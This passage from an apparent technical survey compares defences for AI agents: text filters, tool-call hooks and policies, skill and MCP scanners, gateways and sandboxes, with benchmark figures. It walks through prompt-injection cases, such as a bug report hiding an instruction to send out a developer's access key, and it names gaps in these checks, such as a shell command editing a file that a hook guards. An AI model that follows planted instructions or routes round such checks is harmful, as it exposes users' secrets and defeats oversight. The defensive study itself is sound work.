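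The same provider's filters can perform very differently on different jobs. In TrueFoundry's *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers*, Azure's personal-data filter, a separate service from Prompt Shields, found 86.5% of the personal data with no false alarms, in about 52 milliseconds. TrueFoundry sells a gateway that works with such filters.

### Comparisons on agent actions

Tests on prompts don't show how a filter handles an agent's commands and file changes. Yang (2026) argues in *AgentTrust* that general content filters are badly suited to these actions. For example, Llama Guard's verdict on a command that deletes files depends on the surrounding text and doesn't account for whether the deletion is reversible.

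Yang's own tool, AgentTrust, checks actions before they run, and Yang compared it with other methods on 630 scenarios from software development and operations. Wizwand's *Safety Guardrail Classification on 630-scenario real-world benchmark (independent set)* reproduces some of the results:

| Method | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | Harmful actions missed | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust, rules only | 2.1% | 6.4% | 2 ms |
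| DeepSeek-V3, asked directly | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1,271 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails with DeepSeek-V3 | 98.4% | 0% | 4,315 ms |

NeMo Guardrails missed nothing because it flagged almost everything. DeepSeek-V3 raised few false alarms when Yang used it without the toolkit, so the model is unlikely to be the cause. The prompt or the configuration is a more likely cause, and a different setup might do far better.

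Yang was testing his own product, AgentTrust, even though the benchmark has "independent" in its name. He also patched AgentTrust's rules before the final evaluation, so he does not present the scenarios as unseen. Conflicts of interest are common in this market. Guardrails AI (2025), for instance, published an index of guardrails and named itself a top performer. The sizes of the gaps in these comparisons deserve little trust, though the finding that judging models are slower fits what Datadog and Meta measured.

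### Why most alarms can be false

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but an agent can trigger a great many checks. If each check on harmless text has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 checks is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395, or 39.5%.

Matsuzaki's arrangement checks the user's request and the final answer once each, and every tool call twice, before it runs and after it returns. An agent that makes 24 tool calls therefore goes through 50 checks, which would add nearly a minute and a half at the average delay in that demonstration. In practice the errors are not fully independent, because the harness keeps sending the same history and one odd phrase can set off the filter repeatedly. False alarms would cluster in fewer sessions, so the chance of one occurring in any given session would be lower than the 39.5% expected if errors were independent.

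A separate problem is that attacks are rare, so most of a filter's alarms can be false. Suppose one item in 1,000 is an attack, and the filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. Among 100,000 items there are 100 attacks, of which the filter catches 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless items, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

Catching every attack would raise that share only to about 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 47%. This helps explain why Meta accepted a narrower scope for PromptGuard 2 in return for fewer false alarms. Someone reviewing eleven false alarms for every real one may well start approving flagged items without looking.

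### Attackers who adapt, and the case for layers

Attackers who adapt to a filter get past it much more often than tests with a fixed set of attacks suggest. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) describes using such filters against more sophisticated attackers as an open research problem. A high detection rate on a published benchmark is therefore best understood as evidence that a filter detects known attacks.

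Defenders reply that filters reduce the volume of attacks and that nobody should use one alone. Langflow, which makes a tool for building agents, tells users that its model-based checks can miss violations and should not be their only safeguard. The reply has some merit. Chennabasappa and colleagues note that beginners and automated tools often rely on explicit, repetitive jailbreak wording, which a fast classifier can remove with little computation.

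A second filter helps less if it misses the same attacks as the first. In Meta's test, AlignmentCheck missed 16% of the attacks that had succeeded without a filter, but 23% of the subset that PromptGuard 2 had also missed. Kim and colleagues argue that defences for single components cannot protect an agent by themselves, because much of the risk comes from how its parts work together.

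## Rules that check each tool call

A check on tool calls examines what the agent is about to do, such as opening the file that contains the developer's access key. Unlike a text filter, it doesn't have to recognise the hidden passage in the bug report. The check happens at the hook just before the tool runs, usually the last point at which outside code can stop the action.

### What happens at the hook

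Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes an example hook that blocks destructive shell commands. When the model requests a shell command, the harness pauses and looks for hooks registered for the `PreToolUse` event. Each hook has a matcher that limits it to certain tools, and this one also has a condition that limits it to the delete command, `rm`. If both match, the harness runs the user's script and passes it a record of the call, including the tool's name and arguments, the session ID, the working directory and the location of the conversation transcript. The script returns `deny` if the command contains the text `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

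A script can also return `allow`, `ask` (which leaves the decision to the user) or a changed set of arguments. A refusal can include a reason, which goes into the model's prompt so that the model can try something else or explain the problem to the user. In another example from Anthropic, a hook refuses edits to a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and gives the reason "Cannot modify .env files".

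That hook runs only for the `Write` and `Edit` tools, so a shell command can change the same file without triggering it. To close the gap, the operator would have to add the shell tool to the matcher and have the script work out which files each command touches, which is much harder than reading a file name from an argument.

OpenClaw's equivalent is `before_tool_call`, and OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks* lists what it receives. The two hooks are similar, but a policy written for one may not work in the other:

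| | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| What the check receives | Tool name, arguments, session details and the transcript's location | Tool name and arguments, and for some calls the kind of tool, the programming language or the file paths |
| What it can do | Allow, deny, ask the user or change the arguments | Block, request approval or change the arguments |
| A limit on its power | It cannot override a `deny` rule in the settings | It cannot change the arguments of Codex's own tools |

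Because of the limit on Codex's tools, a plugin that normally removes a secret from an argument would have to block the whole call when an operator runs Codex through OpenClaw.

When an OpenClaw plugin requests approval, the run pauses, and according to OpenClaw, the call proceeds only if a valid approval comes back. The call is blocked if the request times out, the answer is malformed, or no app is connected in which the user could answer. "Allow always" covers only the current call unless the plugin's developer has written code to remember it. OpenClaw also says that once a plugin has requested approval, other plugins can still block the call but can't change its arguments. Otherwise, the agent could send a different email from the one the user approved.

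Claude Code hooks can make the rules stricter but not looser. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that a hook's `deny` holds even when the user has turned off permission prompts.

### Rules about tools, arguments and attributes

A hook provides a place for a check, but someone still has to write the policy. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose policies are lists of rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. The system blocks any call that matches no rule and returns an error so that the agent can adjust and continue its task.

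In their example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email. The policy changes as the agent works:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to Slack. A language model proposes to allow three more tools, which read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post messages.
3. The agent finds the Slack name, and the model proposes to limit Slack messages to that recipient.
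4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the instruction fools the model, the model proposes to allow `send_email`.

Progent checks each proposal with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that P′ allows no call that P did not. Otherwise, it asks for approval. The change in step 3 goes through automatically, while those in steps 2 and 4 need approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval.

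In Shi and colleagues' own tests, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another public benchmark, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. But Progent guarantees only that the policy can't loosen without approval. The harmless request in step 2 and the malicious one in step 4 both come from text in an email, and the approver has to tell them apart. People may do this badly, since participants in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. An operator can also set Progent to approve every expansion, which removes the protection.

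*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for checking only tool calls, which leaves the agent's text replies unprotected, and for relying on policies that people can easily get wrong. The example policy, for instance, fixes the recipient of Slack messages but allows any text in them, so a secret could still end up in Slack.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) bases its rules on attributes, the properties of an agent, tool or request. A policy can refer, for example, to the agent's identity, the tool's attributes and arguments, the destination address and the session history. An operator could mark every tool that sends data out and write one rule for all of them, instead of naming each tool and possibly missing one.

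AgentGuard's client runs beside the agent's tools and sends the details of each call to a central server. The server applies fixed rules, consults a language model or refers the call to a person, and the client enforces the answer. A company can therefore keep one set of rules for agents on many machines. Luo and colleagues provide adapters for LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two common toolkits for building agents, and say that installation takes about ten lines of code. They compare AgentGuard's features with those of ten other systems but report no tests of its accuracy or speed. The server also relies on what the agent's side reports, so a wrong role or trust level will make it apply the wrong rule.

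### A rule that remembers

Suppose an operator wants an agent to send email only to known contacts, and to send none at all once it has read a file of secrets. In pseudocode:

```
when a session starts:
    secrets_read = no

before each tool call:
    if the tool is read_file and the path is in SECRET_FILES:
        secrets_read = yes

    if the tool is send_email:
        if secrets_read:
            deny: "No email after reading a secrets file"
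        if any recipient is not in KNOWN_CONTACTS:
            deny: "Recipient is not a known contact"

    allow
```

The rule about contacts needs only the current call, while the rule about secrets needs a record of earlier ones. The difference shows up over four calls in a session:

| Call | Contacts rule alone | Full policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Email Ana, a known contact | Allow | Allow |
| 2. Email a stranger | Deny | Deny |
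| 3. Read the secrets file | Allow | Allow, and record it |
| 4. Email Ana again with the same text | Allow | Deny |

Calls 1 and 4 are identical, so a rule that receives only the call must return the same decision for both, however carefully someone writes it. A Claude Code hook could read the transcript for the history that distinguishes them, AgentGuard's policies can refer to that history directly, and Strands Box keeps a shared event history for its rules.

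Remembering earlier calls makes the policy stricter than it needs to be. Call 4 might contain nothing secret, but the policy records only that the agent read the file, so the agent can't email anyone for the rest of the session. Information-flow control is more precise because it follows the data itself. FIDES, one such system, tracks both how confidential a piece of data is and how trustworthy it is. Tracking data this way takes more engineering than a yes-or-no flag.

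The policy also has gaps. A shell command could read the secrets file, and the agent could post the contents in a comment instead of an email. Rules for every tool that reads files or sends data out would cover more of these cases. The flag also resets with each session, even if the agent has saved a secret to its long-term memory, so the operator would have to store the flag along with the memory.

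### Judging a command by its effect

Rules based on tool names are of little use for a shell, because a shell is a single tool that can do almost anything. AgentTrust examines the command and estimates what it would do. Yang designed his first 300 test scenarios so that harmful actions closely resemble harmless ones. For example, AgentTrust should let an agent delete a project's downloaded packages but not let it use the same command to delete the whole disk.

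AgentTrust first rewrites a command to undo nine kinds of disguise, such as a command name hidden in a variable, without running any of it. It then compares every version with 42 risk patterns and 170 rules and keeps the most severe result. Of the four verdicts, "allow" and "warn" let the action run, "block" stops it, and "review" passes it to a person or a second policy. AgentTrust can also suggest a safer command, but this never changes the verdict.

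On Yang's larger set of 630 scenarios, AgentTrust missed 6.4% of the harmful actions when it undid disguises and 15.7% when it didn't. A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.2%, so a short blocklist copied from a tutorial probably gives little protection.

AgentTrust still infers a command's effect from its text, and an unfamiliar danger may match none of its rules. It allows unmatched actions by default, whereas Progent blocks anything that no rule permits. Progent's default is safer, but it would be tiresome to use with a coding agent that runs hundreds of different commands. An operator can change AgentTrust's default to "review", the verdict it also gives when part of the system fails.

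AgentTrust also keeps a history of calls and checks it for seven dangerous sequences, such as reading a sensitive file, encoding the contents and sending them out. It raises the risk rating when enough of the steps have occurred in order. Turning this feature off had no effect on accuracy in Yang's tests and saved over 1.5 milliseconds per action. The feature's value is still unmeasured because, as Yang points out, each scenario was a single call with the history cleared beforehand, so there was no sequence to detect.

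### How much fixed rules can enforce

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined how many of an agent's safety requirements ordinary code could enforce, through checks they call symbolic guardrails. Of the 80 agent safety benchmarks they began with, 61% stated no requirements for the agent, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything unsafe. Five benchmarks had checkable rules that applied to all of the agent's tasks.

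They took two of the five benchmarks, one for an airline's customer service agent and one for a car's voice assistant, and treated each sentence of the written policy as a possible requirement. For variety, they added a benchmark for an agent that handles medical records. It had no safety policy, so they used a language model to write 50 requirements. An automated hazard analysis then produced 5,138 more, which they sampled and condensed to 38. They discarded sentences that were not requirements or that the agent could not affect, and judged the rest by hand.

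| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed rules | Tasks completed without and with the rules (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) | 68%, 70% |
| Car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) | 59%, 72% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) | 59%, 67% |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) | |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The other five needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of information.

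The agents completed more tasks with the rules than without them. The gains were statistically significant for the car and medical agents but not for the airline agent. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked call helps because the agent can see from the error message which requirement it broke and try again, instead of finishing with the wrong result. The medical result is weaker than it looks, because an agent with the benchmark's original, more general tools completed 64% of tasks without any rules.

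Without the rules, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one enforceable requirement, even though the agent's instructions included the full policy. With the rules, no runs did, because the same code that counted violations in the first case blocked them in the second. This result therefore doesn't show that the rules were right. For example, the ticket check compares the ticket's owner with a customer ID that the agent supplies. If someone tricks the agent into supplying the owner's ID, the check passes. Taking the ID from the customer's login would be safer.

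These results may not carry over to the developer's coding agent. All three agents had a narrow job and few tools, and none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had checkable rules for the agent as a whole. Fixed rules could probably enforce a smaller share of what people want from a coding agent. Rules with memory would probably matter more, since a coding agent has many more ways to send data out.

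### Fixed rules or a judging model

Fixed rules are attractive where a single mistake could do serious damage, because an operator can read them in advance and predict which calls they will allow. A model that judges each call could still make that mistake, even if it is usually right.

Rules fail when nobody has foreseen the problem or when the requirement depends on judgement. One airline policy forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues show how to enforce this by blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Such a rule is predictable, but it would turn away a customer who writes "I want my money back". It would also be hard to write a rule to stop the agent in Anthropic's incident log that tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Deleting jobs was part of the task,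 so only a comparison with the user's request could show that this was the wrong job.

Yang tested AgentTrust's rules together with a judging model that reviewed every action the rules had not blocked. On the 630 scenarios, the share of harmful actions missed fell from 6.4% to 0.3%, while the share of harmless actions wrongly flagged rose from 2.1% to 4.8%. That is about 21 fewer misses and five more false alarms, but more than half of the scenarios were harmful. At the same rates, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions and one harmful one would produce about 27 extra false alarms, and the chance of stopping the harmful action would rise by about 6 percentage points. The extra alarms might be worth it for an agent with access to a live database, but they would soon annoy someone editing a website.

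In a small pilot on his 300 scenarios, Yang consulted the model only when the rules returned "warn" or "review". This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses with about 30% of the added false alarms, which suggests that the rules had flagged most of the missed actions but rated them too mildly. This arrangement needs fewer model calls, but it gives up the main advantage of a judging model, because actions that no rule covers never reach it.

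### Guardrail code written by models

Another approach is to have a model write new checks as new risks appear. Progent does this within narrow limits, since its model can only propose rules in a restricted format and the solver compares them with the old ones. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, which goes much further. When EVOLVE encounters a risk, a language model writes a small Python program that takes the user's request and the agent's proposed action and returns whether it detects a danger. EVOLVE stores these programs for reuse and merges similar ones.

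The programs can themselves be insecure. Yang and colleagues audited them for ten common types of weakness, such as accepting malicious commands or writing private data to a log. Although the instructions told DeepSeek and GPT-4o to avoid these weaknesses, on average over 20% of their initial programs had at least one. The share reached 50% for GPT-4o's programs for smart devices.

EVOLVE uses a separate model call to audit each program, repair it and audit it again. After three failed rounds it discards the program. For DeepSeek's programs in the programming category, this cut the share with weaknesses from 44.8% to 8.2%.

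Four security researchers who had not worked on EVOLVE also inspected samples without knowing the model's verdicts. They found weaknesses in 86 of 360 programs (24%) from before the repairs and in 26 of another 360 (7%) from afterwards. The model had missed six of those 26. The repairs clearly help, but a model's approval doesn't justify running the code with full access to the agent's machine. EVOLVE runs the code in an isolated container by default.

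Code without these weaknesses can still produce wrong results. One of the published programs, meant to catch malicious commands, would flag an agent for printing a log file after a user asked it to check the log. In EVOLVE, another model makes the final decision and might correct the error, but an operator who copied the program into a hook would lose that safeguard.

Yang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's judgements with and without a stored set of these programs. The programs raised its accuracy from 63% to 78%, mostly by reducing false alarms. However, EVOLVE had built the set while working through the same 252 cases, so the result is weak evidence of how well the programs would handle new risks. The method is also slow for checking every tool call. Only about a third of the cases took ten seconds or less, whereas AgentTrust's rules take about two milliseconds.

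## Scanners and gateways for skills and tool servers

Someone has to decide whether to trust a skill or an MCP server's tool before an agent uses it. Scanners help with that decision, and gateways check the calls the agent later sends to MCP servers.

### What a scanner reads

A skill's instructions are in a file called `SKILL.md`. According to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads the file's header when a session starts, loads the rest of the instructions when a request matches the skill's description, and runs any code the instructions call for. The header, instructions and code can each do harm, so a scanner needs to read all three, along with any permissions the skill declares. For an MCP server, the scanner reads each tool's name, description and arguments, and sometimes the source code.

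Most scanners start by searching for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program, or an access key in plain text. This is quick, but many harmless skills also download software and use keys, so some scanners also use a model to judge whether a skill's actions fit its advertised purpose. For example, a skill that debugs settings might have reason to read all of a machine's environment variables, where programs often keep keys, but a skill that summarises spreadsheets has none.

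OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) includes a sample run on a demonstration skill published by the security company Trail of Bits. The skill is described as summarising a data file, but it also prints every environment variable. Cisco's skill scanner rated it safe, with no findings. NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged it for caution and listed a high-severity issue in the script.

### ClawScan and its profiles

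OpenClaw's ClawScan runs several scanners on one skill and can give their reports to a judge. The judge is an agent that inspects a copy of the skill, can do its own research, and writes the final verdict. ClawScan runs the judge in a Docker container by default, which is a sensible precaution because the agent may read hostile text.

A profile is a saved choice of scanners and judge. The built-in `clawhub` profile matches what the ClawHub marketplace runs in production, according to the documentation for version 0.1.6, from July 2026. It combines SkillSpector and ClawScan's own pattern scanner, with GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness as judge. A team that preferred Cisco's scanner to ClawScan's patterns could put this in a file called `.clawscan.yml`:

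```
version: 1
profiles:
  team-check:
    scanners: [skillspector, cisco]
    sandbox:
      env: [CODEX_API_KEY]
    judge:
      command: codex exec --cd {{ workspace }} --output-last-message {{ output }} - < {{ prompt }}
```

The `env` line passes the judge's key into the container. ClawScan replaces the three placeholders with the folder holding the skill and the reports, the file for the verdict, and the judge's instructions, which the team has to write. The command `clawscan ./my-skill --profile team-check` runs the profile.

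Some defaults can weaken a scan without an obvious error. SkillSpector uses a language model only if the user has supplied a key for one, so the same profile can run a shallower scan on a machine without that key. OpenClaw notes that no judge runs if a user names scanners on the command line without a profile. A project's own profile replaces a built-in profile of the same name, so `--profile clawhub` may not run ClawHub's checks. The command `clawscan profiles -v` shows which settings apply.

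ClawHub's verdict on a skill is clean, suspicious or malicious. "Suspicious" means a user should review the skill before trusting it. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) published the verdicts on 67,453 skills as of May 31, 2026. At that time, ClawHub's review also drew on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines. The judge rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious.

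The judge can overrule a scanner. It rated one skill clean despite a SkillSpector risk score of 100, because the skill's use of the owner's login to copy meeting notes was openly disclosed. It rated a remote control for Roku televisions suspicious, although a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it, because the skill could also take commands through Telegram and this wasn't clearly disclosed. Both verdicts seem reasonable, but many users will probably learn to ignore a warning that appears on more than a third of a marketplace's skills.

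ClawHub blocks downloads of skills that it rates malicious, but Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills still available between February and May 2026. One exceeded the scanners' size limits and got past both ClawScan and VirusTotal. An operator should treat a skill that a scanner could not fully read as unscanned.

### Snyk's and Cisco's scanners

According to Snyk's *Agent Scan*, Snyk's scanner finds the settings of Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and other harnesses on the user's machine, and scans the MCP servers listed there. It can also scan a single skill or a folder of them. Gearscope, a small review site, adds that the scanner connects to each server to fetch its tool list, and looks for risky combinations of tools as well as individual bad ones. Connecting to a server that runs as a local program normally means starting it, so the program may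 run before the user sees the scan results. The scanner also needs a Snyk account token and relies on Snyk's analysis service.

Cisco has separate scanners for skills and for MCP servers. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes the skill scanner as combining signature rules, inspection of source and compiled code, analysis of how data moves through a script, and an optional language model. Users can run its basic checks without an account and scan a folder before installing anything. Cisco's scanner therefore suits someone vetting a new skill, while Snyk's is more convenient for reviewing a machine that already has many extensions.

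### How accurate skill scanners are

Guo and colleagues ran the largest comparison that covers both companies, on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. None of the skill scanners they tested was their own.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Cisco, without a language model | 35.6% | 9.6% |
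| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |

The labels for the malicious skills are fairly strong. A model wrote 3,214 of these skills, and Guo and colleagues kept one only if a coding agent that loaded it in a sandbox carried out the intended attack. For attacks made only of instructions, a second model judged whether the agent had done so. Two researchers checked 300 of the model-written skills and agreed with every label. They also reviewed 703 malicious skills collected from public sites. The remaining 27 malicious skills came from the scanners' own test files. The skills labelled harmless were the most downloaded on ClawHub. They had passed the marketplace's screening, but nobody had reviewed them individually, so a few of the "false alarms" could be correct.

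A clean result can mean very little. Suppose 1% of the skills on offer are malicious, and take 10,000 of them. At the rates in the table, Snyk's scanner would pass about 71 of the 100 malicious skills and 9,697 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The chance that a skill with a clean result is malicious would be

71 / (71 + 9,697) ≈ 0.73%,

compared with 1% before the scan. Cisco's scanner with a language model would lower it to about 0.12%, but would also reject more than a third of the harmless skills.

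Detection rates depend heavily on the attacks tested. Of the 703 skills from public sites, 86% contained instructions for the agent to install a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81% of them. On this narrow set, VirusTotal caught 87.9% and Snyk 77.2%, which would reduce the 0.73% to about 0.23%. Snyk's scanner may therefore work reasonably well against the campaigns seen so far but poorly against anything new.

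Text filters around a model are no substitute. When Guo and colleagues tried several on the same skills, NeMo Guardrails caught 96% of the malicious ones but also flagged 87% of the harmless ones. PromptGuard 2 flagged a larger share of harmless skills than of malicious ones.

Tests of the same scanner also disagree widely. Truong-Le and colleagues tested Cisco's skill scanner while developing a rival system. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged skills from 13 public collections and ran scanners on three they had held out. *SkillSentry* (2026), which also promotes a rival system, used the SkillTrustBench benchmark.

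| Test of Cisco's skill scanner | Malicious / harmless skills | Caught | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a model, Guo and colleagues | 3,944 / 4,000 | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Without a model, Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 / 60 | 91% | 55% |
| Without a model, Wang and colleagues | 839 / 545 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| With a model, Guo and colleagues | 3,944 / 4,000 | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| With a model, Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 / 60 | 85% | 67% |
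| With a model, *SkillSentry* | From SkillTrustBench | 97.0% | 53.7% |

Part of the range from 2.5% to 91% comes from what each team counted as a detection. Truong-Le and colleagues counted even one alert of any severity, while Wang and colleagues counted only high and critical alerts and gave Cisco's scanner only a skill's main text. (In the same test, SkillSpector caught none of the 839 with its language model off.) The choice of model also matters, and Truong-Le and colleagues used a small one that fits on a single machine. Cisco's scanner therefore has no single accuracy figure, and an operator would have to test it with the settings and kinds of skills they use.

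Results that makers report for their own tools need the same caution. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that AI-Infra-Guard, running on the strongest models, caught nearly all malicious skills in SkillTrustBench, a benchmark the tool's makers built. Guo and colleagues measured 86.6% with a smaller model and different skills.

Scanners rarely flag the same skills. In ClawHub's data, VirusTotal, SkillSpector and the pattern scanner together flagged 35,600 skills, of which 82% were flagged by only one scanner and 468 by all three. The scanners check for different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious, while SkillSpector, which mostly warns about excessive permissions and poor disclosure, flagged 14. These counts don't show which scanner is more accurate, because ClawHub's ratings came from a language model that had read the scanners' reports. Koc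 and colleagues, who include employees of NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, also don't treat the ratings as ground truth.

Running a skill before judging it may help more than adding another pattern scanner. Truong-Le and colleagues had an agent try each skill in a sandbox and told it to record dangerous actions instead of performing them. Given only the skill's text, their judging model caught 54 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of 60 harmless ones. With the sandbox records, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged five. Adding findings from static analysis raised the number caught to 68. The sample is small, and the researchers were testing their own system. Each sandbox run could take up to five minutes before the model began its assessment.

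### How accurate MCP scanners are

The results for MCP servers are worse, largely because scanners often read only the tool descriptions, where a flaw such as code that lets a caller read any file on the server won't show up. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner, with GPT-5.4 as the judging model, on 130 servers with known flaws in their code and 130 that two experts had found free of such flaws. The scanner detected 35 of the flawed servers and wrongly flagged 32 of the others. The comparison favours the study's own tool, which had originally discovered 67 of the flawed servers.

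*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran the same scanner offline, using only fixed patterns, on the tool lists from 1,907 agent sessions. It caught 15.9% of the cases with a tampered server, at a false positive rate of 16.3%, so an alarm was essentially no evidence of tampering. The scanner missed planted instructions in unfamiliar wording and could not detect tampering that changed a server's code but not its tool list.

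Static analysis doesn't help if the scanner can't parse the server's language. In a small test in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), it found the problems in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript ones. Running the servers in a sandbox exposed the problems in all nine.

### Why a clean scan goes stale

A scan covers only the files and descriptions that existed when it ran. The publisher can later release an update, change a tool's description, or change a program that the skill downloads. The skills with fake prerequisites depend on such a download. Guo and colleagues also found a skill that added a hook to Claude Code's settings, so every new session fetched and ran code from the attacker, even if the user never used the skill again.

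*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often MCP servers change. The study collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. About 51% had changed their description, packages or network address, and 41% had made a change that left their identifiers the same. Most of these changes may be innocent, since rewording a description counts. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same registry name, and the protocol doesn't notify clients that have already installed them.

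The registry keeps no record of tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check whether a tool's description changed after a user approved it. Kraishan therefore couldn't measure how often that happens.

He also reports that servers with unannounced changes had almost three times the odds of a serious security finding. This is weak evidence that these servers are more dangerous, because only 56% of the findings he checked by hand were real.

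### Keeping an approval current

The simplest remedy is to pin an extension to an exact version, so that it doesn't update until someone has checked the new one. OpenClaw's instructions for the Trail of Bits demonstration do this by specifying one commit, a fixed snapshot of the files. Snyk's recommended command for its own scanner instead fetches the latest release every time. This brings in new detection rules promptly, but it would also bring in a compromised release. Pinning doesn't cover programs that a skill downloads later, or a server that runs on someone else's machine.

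A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is safe, because a malicious publisher can sign files too. In June 2026, ClawHub's signing step was still a proposal.

Rescanning catches some of the changes that pinning can't prevent. ClawScan and Snyk's scanner both run from the command line, so an operator can schedule them. Snyk's also finds newly added servers by itself. Between scans, the agent may use a changed extension that nobody has checked.

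For remote servers, a client or gateway can store a fingerprint of each tool's name, description and arguments at approval, then compare it with what the server sends on every new connection. If they differ, the tool stays off until someone approves it again. Kraishan recommends pinning the fingerprint on the client side because the registry can't do it. A matching fingerprint doesn't rule out a change in the code behind the description, so the gateway still has to check the tool calls.

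### One request through a gateway

Suppose the developer's company puts an MCP gateway between its agents and the bug tracker. Her harness connects to the gateway instead of the tracker, and her agent asks for the open reports of her project. A gateway with a full set of checks would handle the request as follows:

1. It checks the credential that came with the request to establish which user and agent sent it. If several agents share a credential, the gateway can't tell them apart.
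2. It looks up which tools this agent may use. Reading reports and adding comments are allowed, but deleting reports is not. The gateway can also leave the delete tool out of the list that the model receives, so that the model has no reason to try it.
3. It checks the arguments, for example that the project is one the developer works on.
4. It forwards the call to the tracker, preferably with a credential that the agent never receives.
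5. It inspects the tracker's response for secrets or planted instructions, then passes it on, redacts it or blocks it.
6. It records the user, the tool, the arguments and the decision. A log that also keeps full responses will collect any secrets in them and needs protection of its own.

Products cover different parts of this path. Microsoft's gateway mainly authorizes and forwards requests, while agentgateway also inspects responses. Docker's gateway runs tool servers in containers, which normally separates them from the host. FortiAIGate, which Agent Security Index lists under guardrails, checks MCP tool calls and adds spending and rate limits for each team.

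No independent figures appear to exist for how many attacks any of these gateways stop, and the scanner studies didn't test them. The closest evidence on inspecting responses comes from tests of text filters.

### The bug report again

Neither Snyk's scanner nor Cisco's would find anything wrong in the bug-report example, because the tracker's server is sound and its tool descriptions are accurate. The hidden passage is in a report that a stranger may have filed after the scan. In the study of kernel-level evidence, another 2,068 sessions used only the harness's built-in tools, so the scanner had no server to examine.

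The gateway does handle the call that fetches the reports, but only its inspection of the response could stop the passage there.

If the inspection misses it, what the gateway can detect depends on which tools the agent uses next. Calls to the harness's own shell tool don't go through an MCP gateway, so if the agent used that tool to read the access key and send it away, the gateway would log only an ordinary request for bug reports. If the agent instead posted the key as a comment on the tracker, the call would pass through the gateway, where a check for secrets in its arguments could block it.

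## Sandboxes that limit what an agent can reach

A sandbox restricts the commands an agent runs in its own shell, which never pass through an MCP gateway, and it does so regardless of what the agent has read. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, considers this especially useful for people who run small or cheap models, which make more mistakes and are more likely to follow planted instructions. A sandbox's protection depends on how it separates the agent from the machine and on what the operator lets through.

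### From kernel rules to virtual machines

The lightest method leaves a program in the user's own environment and has the kernel refuse certain actions. Macs use Seatbelt for this. On Linux, developers usually combine several parts: Landlock limits which files a process can open, seccomp limits which requests it can make to the kernel, and bubblewrap gives it a private view of the file system that can leave out whole folders. A small tool called runok uses all of these. According to its documentation, *Security Model*, a program can't switch the limits off while it runs, and any program it starts inherits them.

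Codex and Claude Code both run the agent directly on the developer's machine, under rules that limit what it can reach. This adds almost nothing to start-up time, and the agent can use whatever the developer has already installed. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives access to installed tools as the reason for not using containers or virtual machines. Developers constantly change the set-up on their laptops, copying it into a container takes work, and some jobs need tools that run on the host. The drawback is that the agent works among the user's real files, so if the rules omit a folder that should be excluded, the agent can reach the real files in it.

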